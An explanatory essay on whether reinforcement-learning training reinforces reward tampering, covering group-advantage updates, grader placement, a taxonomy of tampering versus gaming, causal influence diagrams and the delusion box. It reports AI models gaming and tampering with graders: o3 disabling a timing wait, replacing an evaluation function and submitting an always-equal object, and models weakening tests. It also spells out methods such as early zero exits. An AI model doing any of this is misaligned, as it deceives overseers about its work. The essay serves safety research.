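# Whether AI training reinforces reward tampering

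## How reinforcement learning uses reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Developers use it on large language models, programs that first learn to predict text, to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Reward tampering means getting a high reward by interfering with the procedure that produces it, for instance by rewriting the scoring code. Even if a system can tamper with its reward, whether tampering becomes a habit depends on how the training algorithm uses that reward.

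A language model might, for example, be trained to repair programs. It receives a copy of a software project, a written description of a bug, and a few tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. When it stops, a test suite (a set of small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should) runs on the result. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at Microsoft Research in much this way, and most of the numbers below come from their set-up.

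The *policy* is the trained model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a repair model, the situation is everything it has read and done so far, and the action is the next command, which it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the bug description to the score. The *grader* is whatever scores the episode, here the test suite. The *observed reward* is the number that reaches the training algorithm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from the intended reward, which would track the task the designers had in mind but which training does not use.

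### One training step

Kim and colleagues give the model 32 repair tasks per step and let it attempt each one eight times, which makes 256 episodes. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so its attempts at the same bug differ. One might correct the faulty function, while another might misread the bug report and change the wrong file. Each attempt is scored with new tests, which fail on the broken program and should pass after a correct repair, and old tests, which passed before and must still pass. The model sees neither the new tests nor their results while it works.

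If two of the eight attempts pass, the group's average reward is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.43. This gives each attempt's *advantage*, which is roughly +1.73 for the two passing attempts and −0.58 for the six failures. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes somewhat more likely to do what it did in the passing attempts and somewhat less likely to do what it did in the failing ones.

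The comparison with a group average comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It replaced a second neural network, usually about as large as the policy, that estimated how much reward to expect. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. A reward of 1 therefore strengthens nothing unless other attempts at the same task did worse. Kim and colleagues discard such groups, and for most of the training they write tasks that the current model solves in about half of its attempts.

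In practice, the reward rarely depends only on whether an attempt passes or fails. In *FrogNano*'s later rounds, a passing attempt loses some reward if it runs too long, and a correct repair that hits a limit on time or length earns only 0.5. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty when the model takes too many steps in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. So even a grader that works as intended rewards several things at once, some of them chosen for the developers' convenience.

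A single training step changes a model only a little, but the changes add up over many steps. Kim and colleagues trained a model for five rounds of 200 steps, or about 256,000 episodes. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.4% to 61.5%.

### The policy-gradient formula

Underneath the worked example lies a rule called REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods. In the notation of *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible, and for a single episode the update is

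$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x).$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y$ is everything the model wrote during the episode. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with those weights produces $y$ given $x$. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the probability of $y$ fastest. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the step size. $R(x,y)$ is the observed reward, and $b(x)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on this task. In the example, the baseline is the group average.

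The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the baseline. Training adjusts the weights to make $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger adjustment when the magnitude of $A$ is larger. A baseline that does not depend on $y$ makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the example, is a later refinement. Working systems also limit the size of each step. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, while Kim and colleagues skip any token whose probability has already moved by more than 0.2 in the direction the update favors.

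The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, and no term represents how the model got it. Suppose that one of the two passing attempts repaired the bug and the other passed by deleting the failing check from the test file. Both have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73, so training makes the deletion more likely by the same mechanism as the repair. The model does not have to know about the reward or work for it. In the repair example, the score arrives after the episode has ended and is used to update the weights, and it need never appear in the text that the model reads.

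The formula also assigns credit crudely. In the group-average method, every token in an episode gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed, and *FIPO* (2026) cites this in arguing for finer-grained methods. A passing attempt may contain a pointless detour along with the edit that fixed the bug, and the update makes both more likely. Over many episodes, the effect on the detour tends to cancel out because it appears in failing attempts too, but Golubev and colleagues warn that spreading one number over thousands of tokens makes learning noisy and inefficient. If an attempt fixed the bug properly and also tampered with a test, without affecting the result, that single update would also make the tampering more likely.

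### Graders and where they run

The test suite is one part of the *reward process*, which includes everything that produces the reward: the scoring code or model, the data it reads, and the people or programs that update it. What a model could tamper with depends a good deal on where these parts are located.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judgments come from people who rate or compare the model's answers. People can't rate a quarter of a million episodes by hand in a reasonable time, so developers usually train a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer and score the episodes accordingly. The reward model normally runs as a separate service, and the policy can influence it only through the text it submits. That text can exploit the reward model's mistakes. If developers retrain the reward model during training, the policy's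 outputs also help shape its later versions. In one variant that *DeepSeekMath* describes, new training data for the reward model comes from the policy's own samples, mixed with 10% of older data.

Learned graders are now used in programming as well. *SWE-World* (2026) describes training for program repair without running any tests. Instead, a language model reads the finished patch and predicts whether the tests would have passed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, allows either a rule-based check or a language model as judge.

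The other main kind of reward comes from automatic checks, and training on it is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where each part of the system runs matters most here, because a repair model can run commands. It runs them in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with a copy of the project on it. The system that updates the weights usually runs elsewhere. For example, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's sandbox system runs episodes separately from the training jobs on the graphics processors. The tests, however, may be in the same sandbox where the model runs its commands.

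*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to catch coding models cheating, deliberately puts the testing script and most of the test cases in the model's working folder, where the model can edit them. Training systems sometimes run the tests on the same machine as the model's work to reduce cost and save time. *Rufus-Air* runs the tests in the sandbox the model has just used, then destroys the sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also scores the work inside the sandbox, but takes some precautions. It hides the project's history while the model works, and controls network access through a privileged process that the model cannot modify.

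A stricter design scores the model's code changes outside the workspace where it made them. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, extract the model's changes to the source code, apply only those changes in a fresh sandbox, and then add the tests, which were never in the model's own sandbox. Altered test files, swapped packages and programs left running stay behind in the old sandbox. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also uses a fresh copy, and removes edits to test settings and to files that run automatically when the programming language starts up.

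Other developers move the grader off the model's machine. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the workspace, the software under test and the private evaluator in separate places. In *OpenFinGym* (2026), a training environment for financial tasks, the grader runs outside the model's container, holds the correct answers in its own memory and accepts submissions through a fixed interface.

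Keeping a model away from the grader does not stop every shortcut. In pilot runs without restrictions, Zhao and colleagues found that models looked up the real fix in the project's later history or on public hosting sites. A model that copies the fix can pass the tests without changing them.

### Four claims

People who worry that AI systems will tamper with their rewards may have any of four claims in mind:

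1. Tampering is possible. Some sequence of actions open to the model would raise its observed reward by interfering with the reward process.
2. An agent that wanted reward would choose to tamper.
3. Training reinforces tampering, so that it becomes more probable from one update to the next.
4. The trained model tampers later, in new tasks or in real use.

Each question needs its own evidence. Whether a model can tamper with its reward depends on permissions and software, and an engineer can often settle this by checking which files the model can write to. Whether an agent that wants reward would choose to tamper depends on the best plan for that hypothetical agent. Training reinforces tampering only if the model tampers in some episode and that episode scores better than the others in its group. The model's later behaviour depends on how a learned habit carries over to situations that training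 never covered.

Training can reinforce tampering even if the model has no interest in reward. The repair model that deleted a failing check might only have been following an instruction to get the tests to pass, but the update would still strengthen the deletion. A model can also try to tamper and gain nothing by it. When Kim and colleagues searched their model's benchmark runs, an automatic filter flagged 21.3% of attempts as suspicious, and a panel of three language models confirmed 2.5% as attempts to cheat, mostly by weakening the tests. None worked, because the system overwrites any edited test before scoring. The confirmed rate stayed at or below 3% across the five rounds of training. This is weak evidence that cheating did not spread because it earned nothing, since these were benchmark runs rather than training episodes and there was no comparison run in which the edits would have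 counted.

Classic arguments about AI risk often went from the first two claims to the last two with little argument in between. Everitt and colleagues are more careful than most, but the same step appears in their argument. They call tampering an instrumental goal (a means to some further end) when the agent is able to tamper and doing so would increase its observed reward, so they expect tampering problems to become more common as agents grow more capable. But they count any agent that optimizes a reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent, which assumes that the system pursues reward. They also say that they are analysing the objective that training sets, and leave aside what a trained model ends up pursuing.

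Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes this step. He argues that in policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Training a system to put rubbish in a bin therefore strengthens its rubbish-collecting, but does not necessarily make it care about the button its trainer presses to reward it. Turner acknowledges that a system that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of the system's reach until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

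## What counts as reward tampering

A system that presses a button to deliver its own reward is clearly tampering, but the cheating that researchers find in language models is harder to classify. A model may hard-code the expected answers into its program, edit the tests, or persuade a judging model to give it a high score. Many writers call all of this *reward hacking*, the umbrella term for getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It includes both reward tampering and *gaming*, which exploits a flaw in the grader without changing the reward process. A better scoring rule can stop gaming but does little to stop a model that can rewrite the rule.

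### Scoring rules, feedback and inputs

According to Everitt and colleagues, anyone who writes a reward function assumes that it will match the reward they intend, perhaps after some corrections, as long as certain conditions hold. For example, the agent must not rewrite the scoring code or corrupt the training feedback. An agent commits *reward-function tampering* if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. This includes changing the function's output as well as changing its code.

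*Feedback tampering* means interfering with how people or programs train or update the reward function. In one hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. They treat this as a form of reward-function tampering, since the agent ends up with a reward function that the designers did not want.

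*Input tampering* corrupts the information that the scoring rule relies on without changing the rule itself. For example, a self-driving car rewarded for arriving might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Changing a sensor reading counts as tampering when it pushes the relationship between the reading and the facts that matter for the task outside the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes its camera image but keeps that relationship within the intended range. A camera with a photograph taped over its lens still accurately shows what is in front of it, but this is tampering because the image no longer reflects the facts that matter for the task.

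An agent can game its reward without tampering with it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in a racing game. It received reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. The game counted every hit correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count.

Everitt and colleagues say that tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a specific kind of gaming, in which false information causes the scoring rule to give the wrong score. It seems more useful to count it as tampering, because the fix is to protect the information, and the rule itself may need no change. Input tampering is also harder to check for than changes to the scoring code. An engineer who suspects a code change can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and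 compare the results, but checking an input requires comparing it with the actual state of the world.

### Why someone has to say what the reward function is

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its observed reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

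Each $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. If the agent steps on a tile, that tile's value changes sign. The designers want diamonds, but the initial values reward rocks. A user also stands on the grid, and if the agent visits the user, the values change to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers expect the agent to visit the user and stay off the tiles, but it can get more reward by avoiding the user or stepping on a tile.

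The usual model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. The grid fits this model if the state includes the two settings along with the positions of the objects. The agent then cannot change the formula above, because it is a fixed function of the state. Stepping on a tile to make rocks valuable is a move that leads to states with higher rewards, like picking up a key in a video game, and the model has no way to distinguish it from a legitimate move.

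Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard decision process cannot show whether reward-function tampering has occurred unless someone also specifies which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers expected to hold. Similarly, a model that repairs programs has tampered if it edits a test file that its trainers use for scoring, but not if it edits the tests because a user asked it to update them.

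Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that avoids the problem by ignoring the distinction. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, exists that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under each function. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round. The definition does not mention how the robot gets its reward, so it covers a robot that neglects the kitchen as well as one that edits the memory where its reward is stored.

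Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with distinguishing it from gaming. They call the distinction "somewhat imprecise". If the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalize every form of it, and failing to do so would be another flaw in that function. This is a fair objection if the distinction is meant to be mathematical, but an engineer who knows which files belong to the grader can still use the distinction.

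### From action to training update

To place a particular case, it helps to follow the score from its origin to its use:

**action → world state → grader input → grader → stored score → training update**

For a repair model, the world state is the software project that its commands change. The grader input is whatever the grader reads, such as the program's output or a clock reading. A computer stores the grader's score until the training algorithm uses it. Gaming changes only the world state and lets an intact grader score the result. Tampering interferes with a later part of this process, such as the grader input or the stored score.

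In practice, the later links are part of the world too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every task specification has a physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and that a real-world agent might be able to change it. "World state" therefore has to mean only the part of the world the task is about.

| Case | Link altered | Classification |
|---|---|---|
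| Hard-coding the expected answers | World state | Gaming |
| Exiting before the tests run | Grader input or grader | Tampering |
| Editing the test file | Grader | Reward-function tampering, if the file is used for scoring |
| Overwriting a timer | Grader input | Input tampering |
| Persuading a judging model | Usually only the world state | Gaming, unless the model falsifies evidence |
| Forging the stored score | Stored score | Reward-function tampering |

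A program with hard-coded answers prints the outputs that the tests expect without computing them. This is not reward tampering, because the grader still runs the real program and reads its real output. The grader's flaw is that it cannot distinguish a lookup from a calculation. The classification is the same if the model got the answers by reading the grader's memory, which is a security failure but does not change the grader.

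Exiting early is a less clear case. A test program usually reports its result to a scoring script through an exit code, where zero means success. If the model's code ends the process with a zero as soon as the tests try to load it, the script records a pass although no test has run. If the grader is just the scoring script, the model has corrupted the grader's input, and if the grader includes the test program, the model has shut down part of the grader. Either way, the model has interfered with the reward process without changing any test file.

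When the reward comes from a judging model, what counts as tampering depends largely on what the judge is supposed to learn from the text. An answer that flatters the judge or sounds more confident than it should is gaming, because it exploits a weakness in the judge, but the judge still reads the actual answer and its weights stay the same. If the policy falsely reports that all the tests passed, and the judge relies on that report, the policy has corrupted the evidence.

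The same difficulty arises with human evaluators. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of gaming human feedback in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made people think it was grasping the object. This could equally be input tampering, since the image no longer showed whether the hand held anything, and nobody had specified which camera views were acceptable. They also imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards easy-to-reach destinations, and see no clear line between satisfying users' preferences and influencing those preferences.

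The last links matter most for a model that can break into its developer's computers. The Cold Takes appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describe an imaginary model, Alex, whose reward passes through a series of operations on company servers. Security holes there might let Alex bypass the official channels. It might also edit the logs of its actions before human evaluators read them, which would be input tampering. Overwriting the score with a higher number would be reward-function tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, even if the scoring code stayed the same.

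### The overwritten timer

The timer example is a real case from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own. OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. A graphics processor works alongside the main program, so for a fair measurement, the timing code has to wait for it to finish before reading the clock. In one run, o3's code disabled this wait. It also found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed, so it appeared to produce the right result in almost no time. METR counted reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs on this task, typically through overwriting the timer or copying the answer.

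In December 2025, Turner argued that nearly all the behaviour people call reward hacking in language models is gaming. He said that models mostly find unintended solutions to the task, such as hard-coding test answers, and he defined tampering separately, as attempts to raise the reward number for its own sake. One reader objected that a model that makes the timer read zero is hacking the measurement, but then noticed that this could also be gaming if the specification amounted to "get a low number from the timer". The reader suspected that the distinction was not a natural one. Another commenter proposed drawing it by where the model had intervened on the causal chain. He counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and accepted that there would be edge cases.

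Treating the timer as an input seems right, because the scoring rule, which gave a better score for a shorter time, was intact but received a false time. Someone who considers the timing code part of the grader would call the same act reward-function tampering, and we can't tell from the software which classification is correct. On either view, o3 interfered with the reward process. The timer therefore shows that the line between input tampering and reward-function tampering is partly conventional, but it is weaker evidence against the line between tampering and gaming.

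Another of METR's examples does blur that line. The grader checked whether o3's result equaled the correct one, and o3 submitted an object that defined equality so that it matched anything. o3 left the grader's source code unchanged and returned the object as an ordinary submission. But the object's definition of equality decided the score, so o3 had in effect replaced part of the grader.

METR counted 47 runs in which an early version of o3 hacked its task, which allows a rough check of Turner's claim. Three tasks account for 29 of the runs, and METR's sample descriptions for those tasks fit gaming, such as computing an answer in advance and storing it so that a script looks fast. The other 18 come from the kernel task and a programming-contest task. In the contest task, o3 sometimes replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success, and sometimes looked for leaked solutions.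 METR does not say how many of the 18 runs used each method. If the descriptions are representative, tampering accounts for at most 38% of the hacking runs. Turner is right that most of these cases are gaming, but replacing the evaluation function is clearly interference with a grader. He could answer that o3's only aim was to pass the task, but its motive does not change which link it altered.

### Alignment tampering

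A model can also change its grader without trying to raise its score. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where a model influences the preference data used to train it, so that training reinforces some undesired behaviour. This can happen because people compare the model's own answers, and the data record which answer they preferred but not why.

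One demonstration of the effect used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give two types of answer to requests containing the words "can you". Its good answers mentioned "AI", whether or not that was relevant, and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair in the preference data. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 chose the version without "AI" in 79.4% of otherwise similar pairs, but a reward model trained on this data chose the version with it in 76.9% of similar pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

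Not all of that rise came from the altered grader. The word also became more common when Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models with no preference for it to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Better answers used the word more often, so selecting for quality also selected for the word. To isolate the altered grader's effect, they trained two other models that had no built-in link between quality and the word. The share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable with the main result, but they suggest that the altered grader explains only part of the rise.

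The policy's outputs changed the grader through the grader's training data. Whether this is feedback tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense depends on what the designers assumed. The designers expected the model's answers to become training data, so the model did nothing unusual. They would also have had to assume that good answers did not share some irrelevant trait, a condition few people would think to write down. Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering because alignment tampering reinforces an undesired behaviour and is not directed at maximizing reward. The model need not be aware that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to the word, and they say it remains an open question whether the effect arises in ordinary training.

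### How the words changed

The classic example of wireheading is a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, who put electrodes in the pleasure centers of rats' brains. The rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat and sleep. Writers on AI borrowed the term for agents that seize control of their own reward, but they define it differently. Everitt and Hutter (2018) listed wireheading separately from *delusion boxes*, in which an agent controls everything its reward function can observe. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term for interfering with how reward is either computed or observed, which includes both reward-function tampering and input tampering.

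"Reward hacking" has had a broad meaning for longer. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 both for overwriting a reward function and for finding unintended solutions. Krakovna and colleagues preferred "specification gaming" and treated it as the broader term, listing tampering as one of the challenges in solving it. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues used "reward hacking" again, for any case where a system optimizes a faulty objective without doing the intended task. They contrast it with misgeneralization, where the feedback may be correct but the system generalizes from it incorrectly.

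All these uses assume that some objective is scoring the system. Once language models were widely used, people also began to say that a model had "reward-hacked" when it cheated on a customer's request. Steven Byrnes, posting as steve2152 in *steve2152's Shortform*, objected that a model working for a customer normally receives no reward. If o3 deletes a customer's tests, it may have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded in training. Or its training may have been cheat-proof but made it ruthless about getting results, which then led it to cheat elsewhere. A commenter cited Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned to write special cases for tests through reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the first explanation for o3, but still thought it wrong to call the customer's case reward hacking.

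*Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests separate names for two things the term is used to mean. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens during training, when a model earns reward for behaviour that its developers did not want to reward. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task that someone describes to the model, whatever the cause. Each can occur without the other. A reward model can teach a policy to overuse a word, which isn't cheating on a task, and training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat even if cheating was never rewarded.

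### Two questions for every case

For any reported case, it therefore helps to ask:

1. Which link in the chain did the model alter?
2. Did the altered score reach the training update?

o3 altered the grader when it replaced METR's evaluation function. But only METR's researchers received the false score, and METR notes that o3 receives no reward for its results on these tests. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in similar training tasks. That is plausible, but as a comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out, a well-designed reward might also have taught o3 to persist in ways that later led it to cheat.

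Kim and colleagues caught models weakening tests, but the system restored the file the models had edited, so the edits never changed a score. A model that hard-codes answers during training can earn a reward that is used to update it, but it hasn't altered the grader, so the update reinforces gaming rather than tampering.

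## When an agent that maximizes reward would tamper

An agent that cared only about its reward would tamper whenever tampering was its best plan. Researchers can work out when that is without training an agent, by describing what its actions can change and how those changes affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues write such descriptions as *causal influence diagrams*, which show causes and effects along with the choices an agent has to make.

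### How to read a causal influence diagram

A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node stands for something that can take different values. A *decision node*, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, drawn as a diamond, is a quantity the agent tries to make large. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their expected sum. Every other node is a *chance node*, drawn as a circle.

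A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means the first node may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means the agent knows the value of the first node when it decides. The agent's policy can use only information from these links.

For a model that repairs programs, the commands it runs would be a decision node, the state of the software a chance node, and the score a utility node. One arrow runs from the commands to the state of the software, and another from there to the score. We could add two more chance nodes, the processor's temperature and the difficulty of the bug. The commands warm up the processor, so an arrow runs from the commands to the temperature, but none runs from the temperature to the score. The difficulty of the bug affects the state of the software, and so the score, but no arrow runs from the commands to the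 difficulty.

An instrumental goal has to be something that the agent can cause and that would increase its observed reward. Both conditions require a chain of arrows, which gives a simple rule:

> Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node.

A directed path follows every arrow in the direction it points. The software lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, so changing it can be an instrumental goal. The temperature isn't on such a path because it doesn't lead to a reward, and the difficulty of the bug isn't because no decision leads to it.

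### The reward function as part of the world

To the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, Everitt and colleagues add the scoring rule as something that can change:

| Node | Type | What it represents | What directly affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_t$ | Decision | The agent's action at time $t$ | The agent's policy, using what it knows |
| $S_{t+1}$ | Chance | The next state of the world | $S_t$ and $A_t$ |
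| $\Theta_*$ | Chance | The scoring rule the designers intend | Nothing in the diagram |
| $\Theta_{t+1}$ | Chance | The scoring rule in force at the next step | $\Theta_t$, $\Theta_*$, $S_t$ and $A_t$ |
| $R_t$ | Utility | The observed reward | $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$ |

With three time steps, the agent's first action can reach the later rewards through the state of the world:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

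This is how the designers want the agent to earn reward, for instance by moving diamonds into the goal area. But the action can also reach the rewards through the scoring rule:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3.$$

The scoring rule lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, so tampering with it may be an instrumental goal. The arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ represents both tampering and legitimate corrections, such as an update the user makes because of the agent's action. The two can be distinguished only by the designers' assumptions.

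### Working out the rocks-and-diamonds grid

The grid with rocks and diamonds shows how much an agent can gain from the second kind of path. Each diamond in the goal area adds $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to the observed reward at every step, and each rock adds $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$. These parameters start at −1 and +1, although the designers want +1 and −1. The agent can have both corrected by visiting the user, or reverse either one by stepping on its tile. Everitt and colleagues draw the grid with one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the best result under each setting is:

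| What the agent does | $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ | $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ | Objects in goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and accepts the correction | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user and steps on the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

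Each object in the goal area adds either +1 or −1 to the reward, so the reward can never exceed the number of objects there. When both kinds of object are in the goal area, the reward reaches that number only if both parameters are +1. The optimal standard agent therefore makes sure both are +1 and collects everything. $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ is already +1, so the agent only needs to visit the diamond tile once and stay away from the user. It could also visit the user first and then reverse $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ at the rock tile.

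Avoiding the user also counts as tampering. In this grid, it is worse for the designers than changing the diamond tile, because an agent that changes the tile still delivers the diamond.

The optimal plan also depends on how much time the agent has. Suppose the detour to the tile and moving the diamond take $k$ extra time steps, during which the agent receives no reward. Over $T$ steps it then receives $3(T-k)$, compared with $2T$ for collecting rocks alone. Tampering yields more reward only if $T > 3k$, so a delay of ten steps is worthwhile only in an episode of more than thirty. The diagram has the same paths for short and long episodes.

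This is one reason Everitt and colleagues word their first claim cautiously, saying that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function". They give one explicit exception: if the reward function already assigns the maximum reward to every state, no change to it could bring the agent more. Such a function would be useless for training because it would reward all behaviour equally, so the exception mainly shows that the incentive to tamper comes from the difference between the reward the agent gets now and the reward it could get.

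An agent can have an incentive to tamper even when its scoring rule starts out correct. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an experiment on a version of the grid in which the rule initially rewards diamonds, as intended. The agent can make the rule reward rocks by pushing a word around the grid, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most reward by pushing the word and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this. It received more reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by the current rule, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. Training did lead to tampering here, though the grid was small enough for the agent to find the trick by trial and error.

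### When the agent controls what the grader sees

A similar path exists for input tampering. Let $O_t$ be the observation on which the scoring rule relies, and let $\Theta^O_t$ describe how that observation depends on the facts. An agent that can change this relationship has the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

In Everitt and colleagues' example, the agent sees only four tiles next to it, and the scoring rule uses only what the agent sees. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Certain tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or rock to its view. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

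Faking the view here would make it harder for the agent to find its way, because it navigates by the same camera. In the diagram, the observation also affects later rewards through the agent's next action. If every path from a node to the rewards ran through the agent's own actions, the agent would have reason to influence that node only to make it more informative. Because the camera is shared, the agent has one reason to keep the view accurate and another to falsify it. If the scoring rule had its own camera, the agent could falsify that camera's view and keep its own clear, so it would have a stronger overall incentive to tamper.

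### The delusion box

The grid doesn't show whether a much more intelligent agent would see through such tricks and do the real task. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that it would not. The paper's agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it is useful for studying the limits of intelligent behaviour because a poor algorithm can't explain its choices.

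Ring and Orseau place a *delusion box* between this agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent acts on the environment and writes a small program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged. The agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the agent can write a program that replaces the reward with 1.

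The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per step if the box exists and it does not use it. Writing the value of each option as an average reward per step gives

$$V_{\text{use}} > P \cdot 1, \qquad V_{\text{not use}} < P \cdot \bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1.$$

The first bound assumes that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing. The second assumes that an agent that does not try gets the maximum reward if there is no box. Both assumptions favor honest behaviour. Even so, using the box is better once

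$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. If it already expects the maximum of 1, the threshold is 100%, which no probability can exceed. Everitt and colleagues' claim has the same exception, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to gain.

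The cap on reward makes the agent relatively cautious by limiting what it can gain from tampering. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number feasible in the programming language, roughly $10^{16}$. With rewards that large, even a tiny probability that the tile works would make it worth visiting.

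Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that do not maximize a reward signal. The first has a goal that its observations can satisfy, and it uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that would count as success. The second tries to predict its next observation, and it uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. The third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It is the only one that avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the outside world from fake observations. The problem therefore also applies to other objectives that an agent can satisfy by controlling what it observes.

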